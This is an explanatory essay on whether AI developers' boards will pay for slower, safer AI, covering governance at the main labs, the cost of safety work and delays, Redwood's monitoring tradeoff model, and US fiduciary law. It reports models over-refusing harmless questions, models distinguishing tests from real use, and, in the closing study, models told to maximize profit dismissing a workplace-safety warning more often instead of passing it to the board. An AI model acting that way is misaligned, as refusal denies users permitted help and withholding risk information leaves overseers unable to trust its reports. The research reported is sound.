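# Commercial pressure on AI developers and whether boards of directors will pay for slower, safer AI design

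## What would a board be paying for?

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. They spend very large sums on chips, data centers and staff, and their investors expect a profit. They also do some work to make their models safer, which takes money, computing power, skilled people and time. A company that puts more of these into safety has less left for keeping up with its rivals. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. The board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing a company and for appointing and removing its chief executive, formally has the final say on whether to accept this loss.

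In 2026 several AI developers turned to the stock market for money. Anthropic priced its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, on November 18 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself was selling 956 million shares, for about $79 billion before fees. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, had filed for its own offering in May. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June without choosing a date. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted to do some things first that are "likely easier as a private company".

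### Who decides inside a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint a chief executive to run the business. Directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders, though courts give them wide discretion in how they meet it. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, such a board usually aims to maximize value for shareholders, who use votes and lawsuits to try to hold it to that goal.

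Many technology companies change the start of this chain by issuing classes of shares with unequal voting rights. A founder can then sell most of the company and still win most votes, which makes the founder a controlling shareholder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

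A board typically approves the annual budget, large fundraising and the biggest contracts, and leaves launch dates, staffing and the daily allocation of chips to the chief executive. Whether directors see a safety measure therefore depends a lot on its size and form. Setting aside a tenth of the company's chips for safety research all year will show up in the budget, but a decision to add or cut two weeks of testing before a launch may never reach the board. Directors also rely on management for most of what they know about a model, so a chief executive who wants to release it has some control over how they see the choice.

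Some AI developers have set up ways for safety decisions to reach their directors. OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose plans it would review. The committee now sits within the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The foundation can halt the release of a model, according to *November update*, an assessment of the arrangement by the campaign group Not For Private Gain. At Anthropic, the outside trustees who elect some of the directors receive advance notice of certain major board actions, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains.

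A board can have the formal power to decide without being able to use it. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

### Who controls the main AI developers

- OpenAI: the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It held only 26% of the shares when this structure took effect in October 2025, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors.
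- Anthropic: a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as leaving the founders largely in charge, because they and the employees can jointly overrule the trust.
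- Google: the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at the parent company, Alphabet, with a far smaller part of its shares, which is the complaint behind a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. A proposal on board oversight of AI was on the ballot at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, as Boardroom Alpha records, and the two men could have defeated it without anyone else's help.
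- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the votes through a class of shares with extra voting rights. Other shareholders cannot outvote him.
- xAI: its owner, SpaceX, has a class of shares with ten votes each, and Elon Musk's holding of them lets him elect a majority of the board. He can also decide any other matter that needs shareholder approval, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

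So ordinary investors could not vote out a board at any of these companies for spending too much on safety. They can still refuse to buy new shares, or sell the ones they have. The people in control also own a lot of stock themselves. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price, each holding is worth roughly $20 billion, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Even OpenAI's nonprofit had a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025.

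### What safety work consists of

Safer design is a collection of quite different activities, and they draw on different budgets.

- Alignment research looks for ways to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Its main cost is scarce researchers, who could otherwise be making the model more capable.
- Testing before release checks what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that several AI developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also find that reliable testing has become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use.
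- Security protects the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief who copies them has the model, and can strip out its safeguards.
- Monitoring means watching a model in use, to catch both people who misuse it and actions that nobody asked the model to take. It needs staff and computing power for as long as the model runs.
- Safety experiments need computing power too. Unless a company reserves some, its safety researchers have to compete for chips with paying customers and with the teams training the next model.
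- Waiting means leaving a model untrained, unused or unreleased until some of this work has caught up.

Many AI developers have written down when they would do these things. These published policies, called safety frameworks, cover which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures remain voluntary, so a company can usually change its own framework.

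A company can delay a model at several stages. The first is pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. Postponing it delays everything after it, including revenue, while the company keeps paying for its chips and data centers. After pretraining, developers refine the model for particular tasks and usually begin using it internally for programming and research before releasing it to the public. A company that delays only the release loses sales but can keep using the model to build the next one.

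A limit on internal use may hurt a developer's business more than outsiders would guess. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A safety measure that kept a new model from Anthropic's own researchers would directly hinder that plan, even if no customer noticed.

Withdrawing a model already on sale is different from delaying the next one. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* illustrates the difference with a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic's two most powerful models suspended. Customers lost access, much as they might in a voluntary pause. But a board that chose to pause would be delaying its next model on terms it had set beforehand, and the government's order is little evidence of whether a board would do that.

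### Safety that customers buy and safety that protects everyone else

Some safety is part of product quality. A company that pays for an AI programming assistant does not want it to delete files or invent facts, and will switch to a competitor if it does. This reliability brings in money, so a board has the same reason to fund it as to fund a faster or cheaper product.

Protection against rare but very large harms is a separate thing for a board to pay for. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) arranges the dangers of AI by scale. At the small end, a model gives a user bad health advice or defames someone. At the large end, it helps a malicious person develop a weapon of mass destruction, or acts on its own against humanity as a whole. A user who gets bad advice can complain, sue or leave, but most victims of a weapon would never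 have been customers.

Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the company and so does not reduce its profits. For example, a dye factory might save $1 million a year by dumping its waste into a river, while a fishing village downstream loses $3 million because the fish die. The factory's accounts show a saving, but the factory and the village together are $2 million worse off.

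An AI disaster may also hurt the company that causes it, which gives shareholders a reason to pay for some protection, but far less than the public needs. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a safeguard lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to the world. Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, so it is worth at most $1 billion to them. A board that considered only its shareholders would pay up to $1 billion for the safeguard and reject it at any higher price, even though the public would gain at any price below $10 billion.

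Reliability and protection sometimes overlap. Strong security keeps model weights from terrorists and trade secrets from competitors, and the value of protecting the trade secrets may cover the cost. Monitoring can catch a dangerous user and also an agent about to wreck a customer's database. The hard cases for a board are measures that have no commercial benefit, such as a long delay to a model that customers already want.

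### The worry, and the reply to it

The pessimistic argument begins with the need for capital. Building frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability so far, costs more than most AI developers earn. Nate Elliott, an analyst whom O'Brien quotes, sees few places other than the stock market where OpenAI could raise the money it needs. Investors expect a return, and many want it fairly soon. Extra safety work adds to expenses immediately, but its benefit is preventing a disaster that would come at an unknown date and mostly harm other people. Any delay also loses customers and staff to competitors. A board that answers to investors will therefore fund only the safety work that helps sell the product, even if no director wishes anyone harm.

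Putting better people in charge may not be enough to protect a company from commercial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. A bidder offers shareholders a high price, planning to run the company in a more harmful and more profitable way. Each small shareholder knows that one holding will not change the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors anticipate this and adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep control. A hostile bidder could hardly get past the voting arrangements at today's leading AI developers, so this mechanism does not apply to them directly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees who own shares, and suppliers of computing power with a stake in future profits, can instead push a company toward profit without any shareholder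 vote. Its main evidence is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 after the board fired him. This is only one case, and the employees may have had motives besides money, but the board lost to people it depended on despite having full legal authority.

Competition adds to the pressure. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that one company's caution does little for humanity if its competitors don't slow down, and that companies promising higher profits will probably raise capital more easily. Investors may also value a company less because of its stated mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised that possibility because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

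The best argument for paying is that an unsafe product destroys the value of the company that sells it. A serious accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so even a board that cared only about the share price would have reason to pay to prevent one. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), John Havens of the engineering body IEEE argues more hopefully that working through safety standards takes time but builds trust and leads to a better product. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption. The companies with the most to lose are now very large. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total value of around $1.4 trillion at the offering price.

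This answer is convincing for reliability, where failures are frequent and customers can see who caused them. For rare disasters it holds only in part. A shareholder who plans to sell in two years gains from preventing a disaster in the fifth year only if the next buyer cares about it, and buyers can price a danger only if they can judge its size. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic does tell investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors about their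 money. Still, a shareholder trying to work out what a safety measure is worth has much more information about the company's losses than about anyone else's.

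## How much does slower, safer development cost an AI developer?

A board can estimate what a safety measure costs more easily than what it prevents, but AI developers publish few of the figures an outsider would need. Based on the available numbers, safety staff and safety training appear fairly cheap by the industry's standards, and delay appears to be the large expense.

### Staff and computing power

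Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money that goes into making models more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which reports the count behind that column, about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The number ranges from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. The count is rough because Olson did not define "safety", which could cover jobs as different as removing abusive accounts and studying deception in models.

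The developers could supply better numbers, but most have not. A survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many technical staff work on each of their safety teams. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

The wage bill looks small even on a high estimate. If each of Olson's 373 people cost $2 million a year, the four companies together would pay about $750 million a year, while Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate leaves out the value of the other work those people could be doing.

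Computing power costs more. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Reserving a tenth of that for safety would have cost nearly $1 billion in six months. The amount safety research actually gets is hard to find out. The research group Epoch AI estimates what developers spend on research computing, serving customers and staff, but it doesn't list safety separately. OpenAI gave a rare public number in 2023 when it pledged 20% of its computing power to one safety team, but the pledge doesn't show what OpenAI actually spent. Any such figure would also depend on how safety work is defined, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better could count as safety work or as product development.

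### What safety training does to a model's abilities

In its narrow sense, the alignment tax is the ability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave well. Such training also takes computing power, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an early estimate of how much. It describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper measures computing in petaflop/s-days, each a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 of these. Teaching it to imitate good answers took 4.9, and training the main version on ratings took 60, so the two together added less than 2%.

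OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, further alignment work was more cost-effective than a larger model. This kind of safety work improves the product. They also warned about methods without this advantage: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

Later researchers found that the same kind of training can weaken abilities that matter less to those customers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. In another study it covers, Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also weakened its general abilities more. Two sets are too few to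 establish a rule, but the result shows that a method that does little harm to one kind of model's abilities may do more harm to another's.

Comparing such results is difficult because researchers define the tax differently:

- *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score on general tests after safety training from its score before. A model that drops from 80 to 78 has paid two points. The paper's own method tries to reduce the loss by limiting each safety adjustment to changes that should leave general performance alone.
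- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sets a required level of safety first and measures the ability a model loses in reaching it. Researchers can then express the loss as the amount of training computation it is worth, which makes it easier to put a price on. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. A loss worth 5% of that computation, a made-up figure, would be worth about $25 million.
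- *The Alignment Veto* (2025) counts unnecessary caution. Across questions covering 16 countries, models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. Larger models did no better or worse, so the training recipe probably matters more than size. Some models refused even though their internal probabilities matched the answers people give. They had kept the knowledge, but a customer would still have gone without an answer.

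*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. In an encouraging case, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added artificial text about AI to the material a model first learns from and found only a marginal effect on general abilities. The method also fits into existing training without new algorithms, which matters because engineers' time is part of the cost of safety. A board still can't tell from these studies how much its own frontier model would lose. But the loss clearly depends on the method, so a developer that looks for a method with a smaller loss has a fair chance of finding one.

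### Why time is the largest cost

A safety measure that delays a model has a much larger effect on revenue. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If a model sells best for only about half a year before a newer one replaces it, a six-week delay takes away a large part of its commercial life. The 80% figure overstates how much revenue new models add, because many customers switched from an older Claude model and would have kept paying for it.

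Fast growth makes each week of delay more expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second.

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its precautions could slow its progress relative to rivals. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much the precautions would slow Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some of these sacrifices may come soon. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the November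 version of the filing adds that Anthropic expects that it may "imminently" reach the point at which its safety framework treats AI as dramatically accelerating progress. This could bring further safety requirements.

Outside testing also takes weeks, though a company can run it alongside other work. In the Future of Life Institute survey, two developers said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks. One developer had these tests finished before most of its staff could use the model, and another let staff use it first. Early staff access saves time but exposes the company to problems the testers have not yet found.

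### Bills that arrive during a delay

AI developers reserve chips and data centers years before they know how much they will sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may not earn enough to pay for what it ordered.

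The published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely, mostly because they cover different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $266 billion | Commitments at June 30, 2026, from the October prospectus |
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing, as Kahn counted them in October |
| Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of computing chips, also from Kahn |
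| About $895 billion | Purchases and leases signed as of and after September 30, from the November 2 filing |
| About $901 billion | The updated total in the November 10 filing |

The $266 billion figure stops at the end of June. The $895 billion figure includes leases, as well as contracts that Anthropic signed in the following months, so the increase seems to come from both new deals and a broader count. New or larger deals certainly account for some of it. Rijo notes that the commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the filings of October 26 and November 2.

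For a board considering a short delay, the payment schedule matters more than the total. Of the $901 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and about half falls due after 2030. Six weeks of the first year's payments come to about $8 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, but some contracts are more flexible. The SpaceX agreements, for example, can be ended on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

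Anthropic would owe the $8 billion whether or not it waited, so that sum is not a cost of waiting. A delay costs the value of the work the chips would have done, minus the value of what they do instead, such as serving existing customers or running safety experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, artificial training data and other research. A company might also save some money while it waits. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs it much more than long-term capacity, and it could perhaps let some of those rentals lapse.

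Long contracts put pressure on a board even when founders can outvote shareholders who dislike a delay, because the company still has to pay Google and Amazon. In a passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic tells investors that to meet these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Amodei says the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If that is right, a delay of some weeks should not threaten its ability to pay, but a pause of a year or more might.

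### What a six-week delay could cost

Anthropic's third-quarter figures allow a rough estimate of what a six-week delay would cost. Six weeks is the minimum delay that Anthropic announced for its next training run in November 2026.

Suppose that a company's revenue is $17 billion a quarter and would grow by another 47% in the next quarter, to about $25 billion, without a delay. Now suppose that a delay holds back all growth by six weeks. Six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter, so revenue would normally grow by a factor of 1.47^(6/13), or about 1.19, in that time. The delay therefore leaves the next quarter's revenue about 16% lower, at about $21 billion, a loss of roughly $4 billion.

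Most of this lost revenue would also be lost profit. Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, and it has to pay for much of its computing power anyway.

But $4 billion is probably an upper bound for that quarter. The calculation assumes that sales stop growing for six weeks, but sales of older models can keep growing during the delay as existing customers find more uses and new ones sign up. A training delay may also delay the release by less time, because engineers can use it to prepare data, fix problems that would have interrupted the run, or shorten a later stage. Growth may also be slower. At 20% a quarter, the same six weeks would put revenue about 8% behind, a loss of about $1.6 billion.

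The true cost could be higher for two reasons. The calculation leaves out existing customers Anthropic could lose if a rival released a much better model during the wait. The loss would also continue beyond one quarter if the company never made up the six weeks. One way to estimate the whole effect is to assume that all future profits arrive six weeks late and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The company would then be worth about 1.1% less, or about $15 billion for Anthropic, valued at around $1.4 trillion.

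These are large sums, but Anthropic could afford them. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale brought in tens of billions more. A board would worry more about falling behind competitors, because money can't easily reverse that.

### Which measures a developer adopts

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* helps in thinking about which of these costs a developer will accept. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

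One way to measure usefulness is to compare how fast the developer progresses with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its own AI. In a made-up example, a developer will accept a slowdown of 5%. Monitoring its AI agents would slow it by 1% and remove a tenth of the risk. Tighter limits on what the agents can access would slow it by 3% and remove slightly more. Holding back each new model for months would slow it by 30% and remove half the risk. The developer adopts the monitoring and the access limits, which together slow it by 4%, and rejects the long delay, even though the delay would remove the most risk.

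Someone who wants more safety can therefore make safety measures cheaper or persuade the developer to accept a larger sacrifice. A cheaper monitor or a training method with a lower alignment tax requires no more sacrifice than the developer already accepts. Refusing to train or release a model whose risks the developer can't control usually requires more.

A developer may reject safety measures that cause long delays even if it cares a great deal about safety. Redwood describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same values and beliefs as the people urging caution but is under pressure to continue. It might have a competitor a year behind and believe that being overtaken would be a disaster. This developer sees a long delay as a safety risk too, so it looks for measures that take little time. Oddly, if such a developer becomes more capable, it should put more resources into safety,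 because each further gain in speed is worth less to it. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

The model can also apply to a developer that cares less about the danger than some of its employees do. If valuable researchers threaten to leave, the company may agree to safety measures up to some total cost. Employees are in a good position to choose effective measures and to check whether the company keeps its word.

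The model fails when the pressure comes from people who have different priorities or know less about the risks. A company that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. This favors measures that outsiders can easily understand and verify, whether or not they reduce the risk much. For example, a board might approve an expensive public testing program but reject a cheaper change to internal monitoring that would prevent more harm. Redwood Research considers this badly targeted pressure plausibly more important than the simple case. A legal limit on total risk would in theory restore the incentive to choose efficiently, but Redwood doubts that governments will set one that works, because it expects companies' own risk estimates to be inaccurate.

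## Does the law make directors put profit first?

American courts give directors wide freedom to spend money on safety, or to approve a costly delay for it, as long as they can connect the decision to the company's long-term interests. Directors have no general legal duty to maximize short-term profit, though people often say they do. The law becomes stricter in a few situations, mainly when a company is up for sale or when directors use their power to block other shareholders.

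Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts set most of the relevant rules. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rules do not govern its directors.

### What directors owe shareholders

In Delaware, directors' fiduciary duty of care requires them to gather the relevant information before making a decision. Their duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for personal gain. Shareholders who think directors have broken either duty can sue them, but often only on the company's behalf, in which case any damages go to the company.

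When shareholders challenge an ordinary business decision, Delaware courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. Under this presumption, known as the business judgment rule, a judge will leave the decision alone if it had any rational business purpose. Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, lacked important information or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that what they did was entirely fair.

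Suppose an AI developer's safety staff tell the board that tests can't rule out a new model helping someone attack a power grid. The directors ask what a six-week delay would cost, hear an estimate of $4 billion, discuss the alternatives and vote to wait. They record that an attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose, even if the danger proved imaginary, because courts look at how directors reached a decision rather than its outcome. Delaware also lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do.

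The business judgment rule leaves the choice to directors, so it would equally protect a board that listened to the same warning and released the model anyway, provided the release was legal.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that under Delaware's norm of maximizing shareholder wealth, profit should take priority over safety when the two conflict. But they also accept that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway. These positions are compatible because shareholder value is the official goal, but judges rarely check whether a particular decision serves it.

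### Three cases that mark the limits

People who argue that the law makes directors put profit first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. The company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, had stopped paying special dividends. He had also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and he planned to roughly double the factory and build an iron smelting plant. He said openly that he wanted to spread the benefits of the business to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

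The court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million. It wrote that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors cannot replace this purpose with another. But it refused to block the expansion. The judges knew that the lower price gave up at least $48 million a year and that the plan would make the business less profitable at first. They explained that "the judges are not business experts" and that companies often have to plan for a distant future.

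Rhee (2023), a law professor, calls the court's remark about profit in Dodge v. Ford gratuitous. The outcome supports a narrow reading of the case, which is that a company with far more cash than its plans required could not keep nearly all of it from its shareholders. Safety research and testing are more like the factory, which the court let Ford build, than the dividend Ford withheld, because the company is spending the money on its own product. The decision also came from a Michigan court, so it does not bind Delaware's courts.

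*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) comes closer to forbidding a social mission. eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist, a classified advertising website. The other two shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, ran the site largely as a free public service. After eBay launched a competing site, they used their control of craigslist's board against eBay. Among other measures, they adopted a poison pill, which makes it very costly for an outsider to build up a large stake. In practice, it kept eBay from selling its shares as a single block. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture from whoever might own the company after they died.

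The judge praised their public spirit but canceled the poison pill. Because the two men had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders. The judge wrote in the Delaware Courts opinion, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." The judge also canceled a share issue but allowed a change to board elections that left eBay unable to choose a director on its own, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

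Courts examine a poison pill more strictly than ordinary spending because directors can use one to protect their own positions. For everyday decisions, the eBay opinion confirms that judges will not question directors' rational belief that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. The court did not order craigslist to charge more for its listings.

The case matters for a board that wants to pay more for safety than its shareholders could get back. Suppose the board of an ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet or Meta, paid $5 billion for the safeguard in the earlier example, which was worth $10 billion to the world but at most $1 billion to the developer's shareholders. If the directors believed that the safeguard would protect the company's reputation and future sales, a judge would probably not question their estimate. If they wrote down that shareholders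 would lose $4 billion and that this did not matter, they would risk a lawsuit. Directors therefore have a legal reason to justify safety in commercial terms, even when their main concern is the public.

The strictest rule applies when a company is for sale. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company resisted a hostile takeover by agreeing to sell to a friendlier buyer, on terms that included protection for the company's lenders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors facing a takeover could consider groups such as lenders only if shareholders got some related benefit. *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) explains that once a sale or break-up was inevitable, the directors had to seek the highest price for shareholders. According to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), directors must now take reasonable steps to get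 the best price available, both in a sale and in other deals in which control changes hands.

If two companies made cash offers for an ordinary AI developer, its board could therefore have to accept $110 billion from the one that planned to close the developer's safety team over $100 billion from the one that would keep it. But the Revlon rule does not apply when a board sets a safety budget, delays a model or makes a normal share offering, because none of these sells control of the company. A board can also usually refuse to sell the company.

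### The duty to find out about serious dangers

Directors can also break their duties by not learning about a danger in time. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting serious risks, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignored it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people (Strine, 2019). According to the shareholder's complaint, the company received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings did not mention them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.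 The directors answered that government inspectors visited the factories and that managers kept the board informed about operations. Strine found this inadequate because food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream company, and the court let the suit go ahead.

Morgan Zurn, another Delaware judge, reached a similar conclusion about Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airplanes crashed. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes a board that had no committee responsible for airplane safety and whose first call after the first crash was optional for directors. Boeing's own analysis had found that if a flight-control program activated and a pilot took more than ten seconds to identify and respond to it, the result would be catastrophic. There was no evidence that managers had told the board about the chance of such a failure. Zurn was deciding only whether the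 suit could continue, so she took the shareholders' allegations as true. The case never went to trial, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the board agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

Most Caremark claims fail. Strine lists several that courts dismissed, including one against General Motors' directors after the company's conduct led to customers' deaths, and one against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. A board can usually defeat such a claim by showing that it had a monitoring system, even one that worked badly.

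It is not yet clear how far this duty covers AI hazards. The argument that it does is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. Alphabet and Meta have large advertising businesses, so their directors could more easily argue that AI safety is only one risk among many. The duty is also harder to apply to AI because Strine and Zurn both gave weight to the fact that government regulators already oversaw food and airplane safety. The claim against Citigroup's directors, by contrast, concerned business losses. Where no law sets a safety standard for a model, directors can say that releasing it was an ordinary business risk. This defense should weaken as governments adopt binding rules for frontier models.

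If the duty does apply, it mainly requires that safety information reach the board. A developer would need something like a committee to oversee dangerous capabilities, a regular schedule for discussing them and a rule that managers report bad test results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the kind of arrangement that courts look for. Directors could meet this duty without approving any particular safety budget or delaying a release. They could hear a warning, discuss it seriously and decide to release the model.

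The duty also protects the company's value, not the public. Zurn acknowledges that the main victims of the crashes were the people who died and their families, but the suit was about the billions of dollars Boeing and its shareholders lost. Outsiders harmed by an AI model would have to bring their own claims under other laws.

### When an AI model decides what the board hears

Directors depend on others to tell them about problems, and companies can now give part of that work to AI. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So, who teaches at MIT's business school, tested whether an instruction to pursue profit changes what a model passes on to the board. He had eight models act as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace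 accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that they were still below the official threshold for concern.

The experiment consisted of 3,600 trials, divided equally among three versions of the instructions:

| Instructions | Trials in which the model advised telling the board |
|---|---|
| No stated objective | 74.4% |
| Maximize profitability | 60.5% |
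| Maximize profitability, with the costs of needless alarms and missed dangers spelled out | 66.0% |

The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of trials under every version, but they used financial arguments to dismiss it more often when there was a profit objective. The effect varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, while OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk about 21 percentage points more often.

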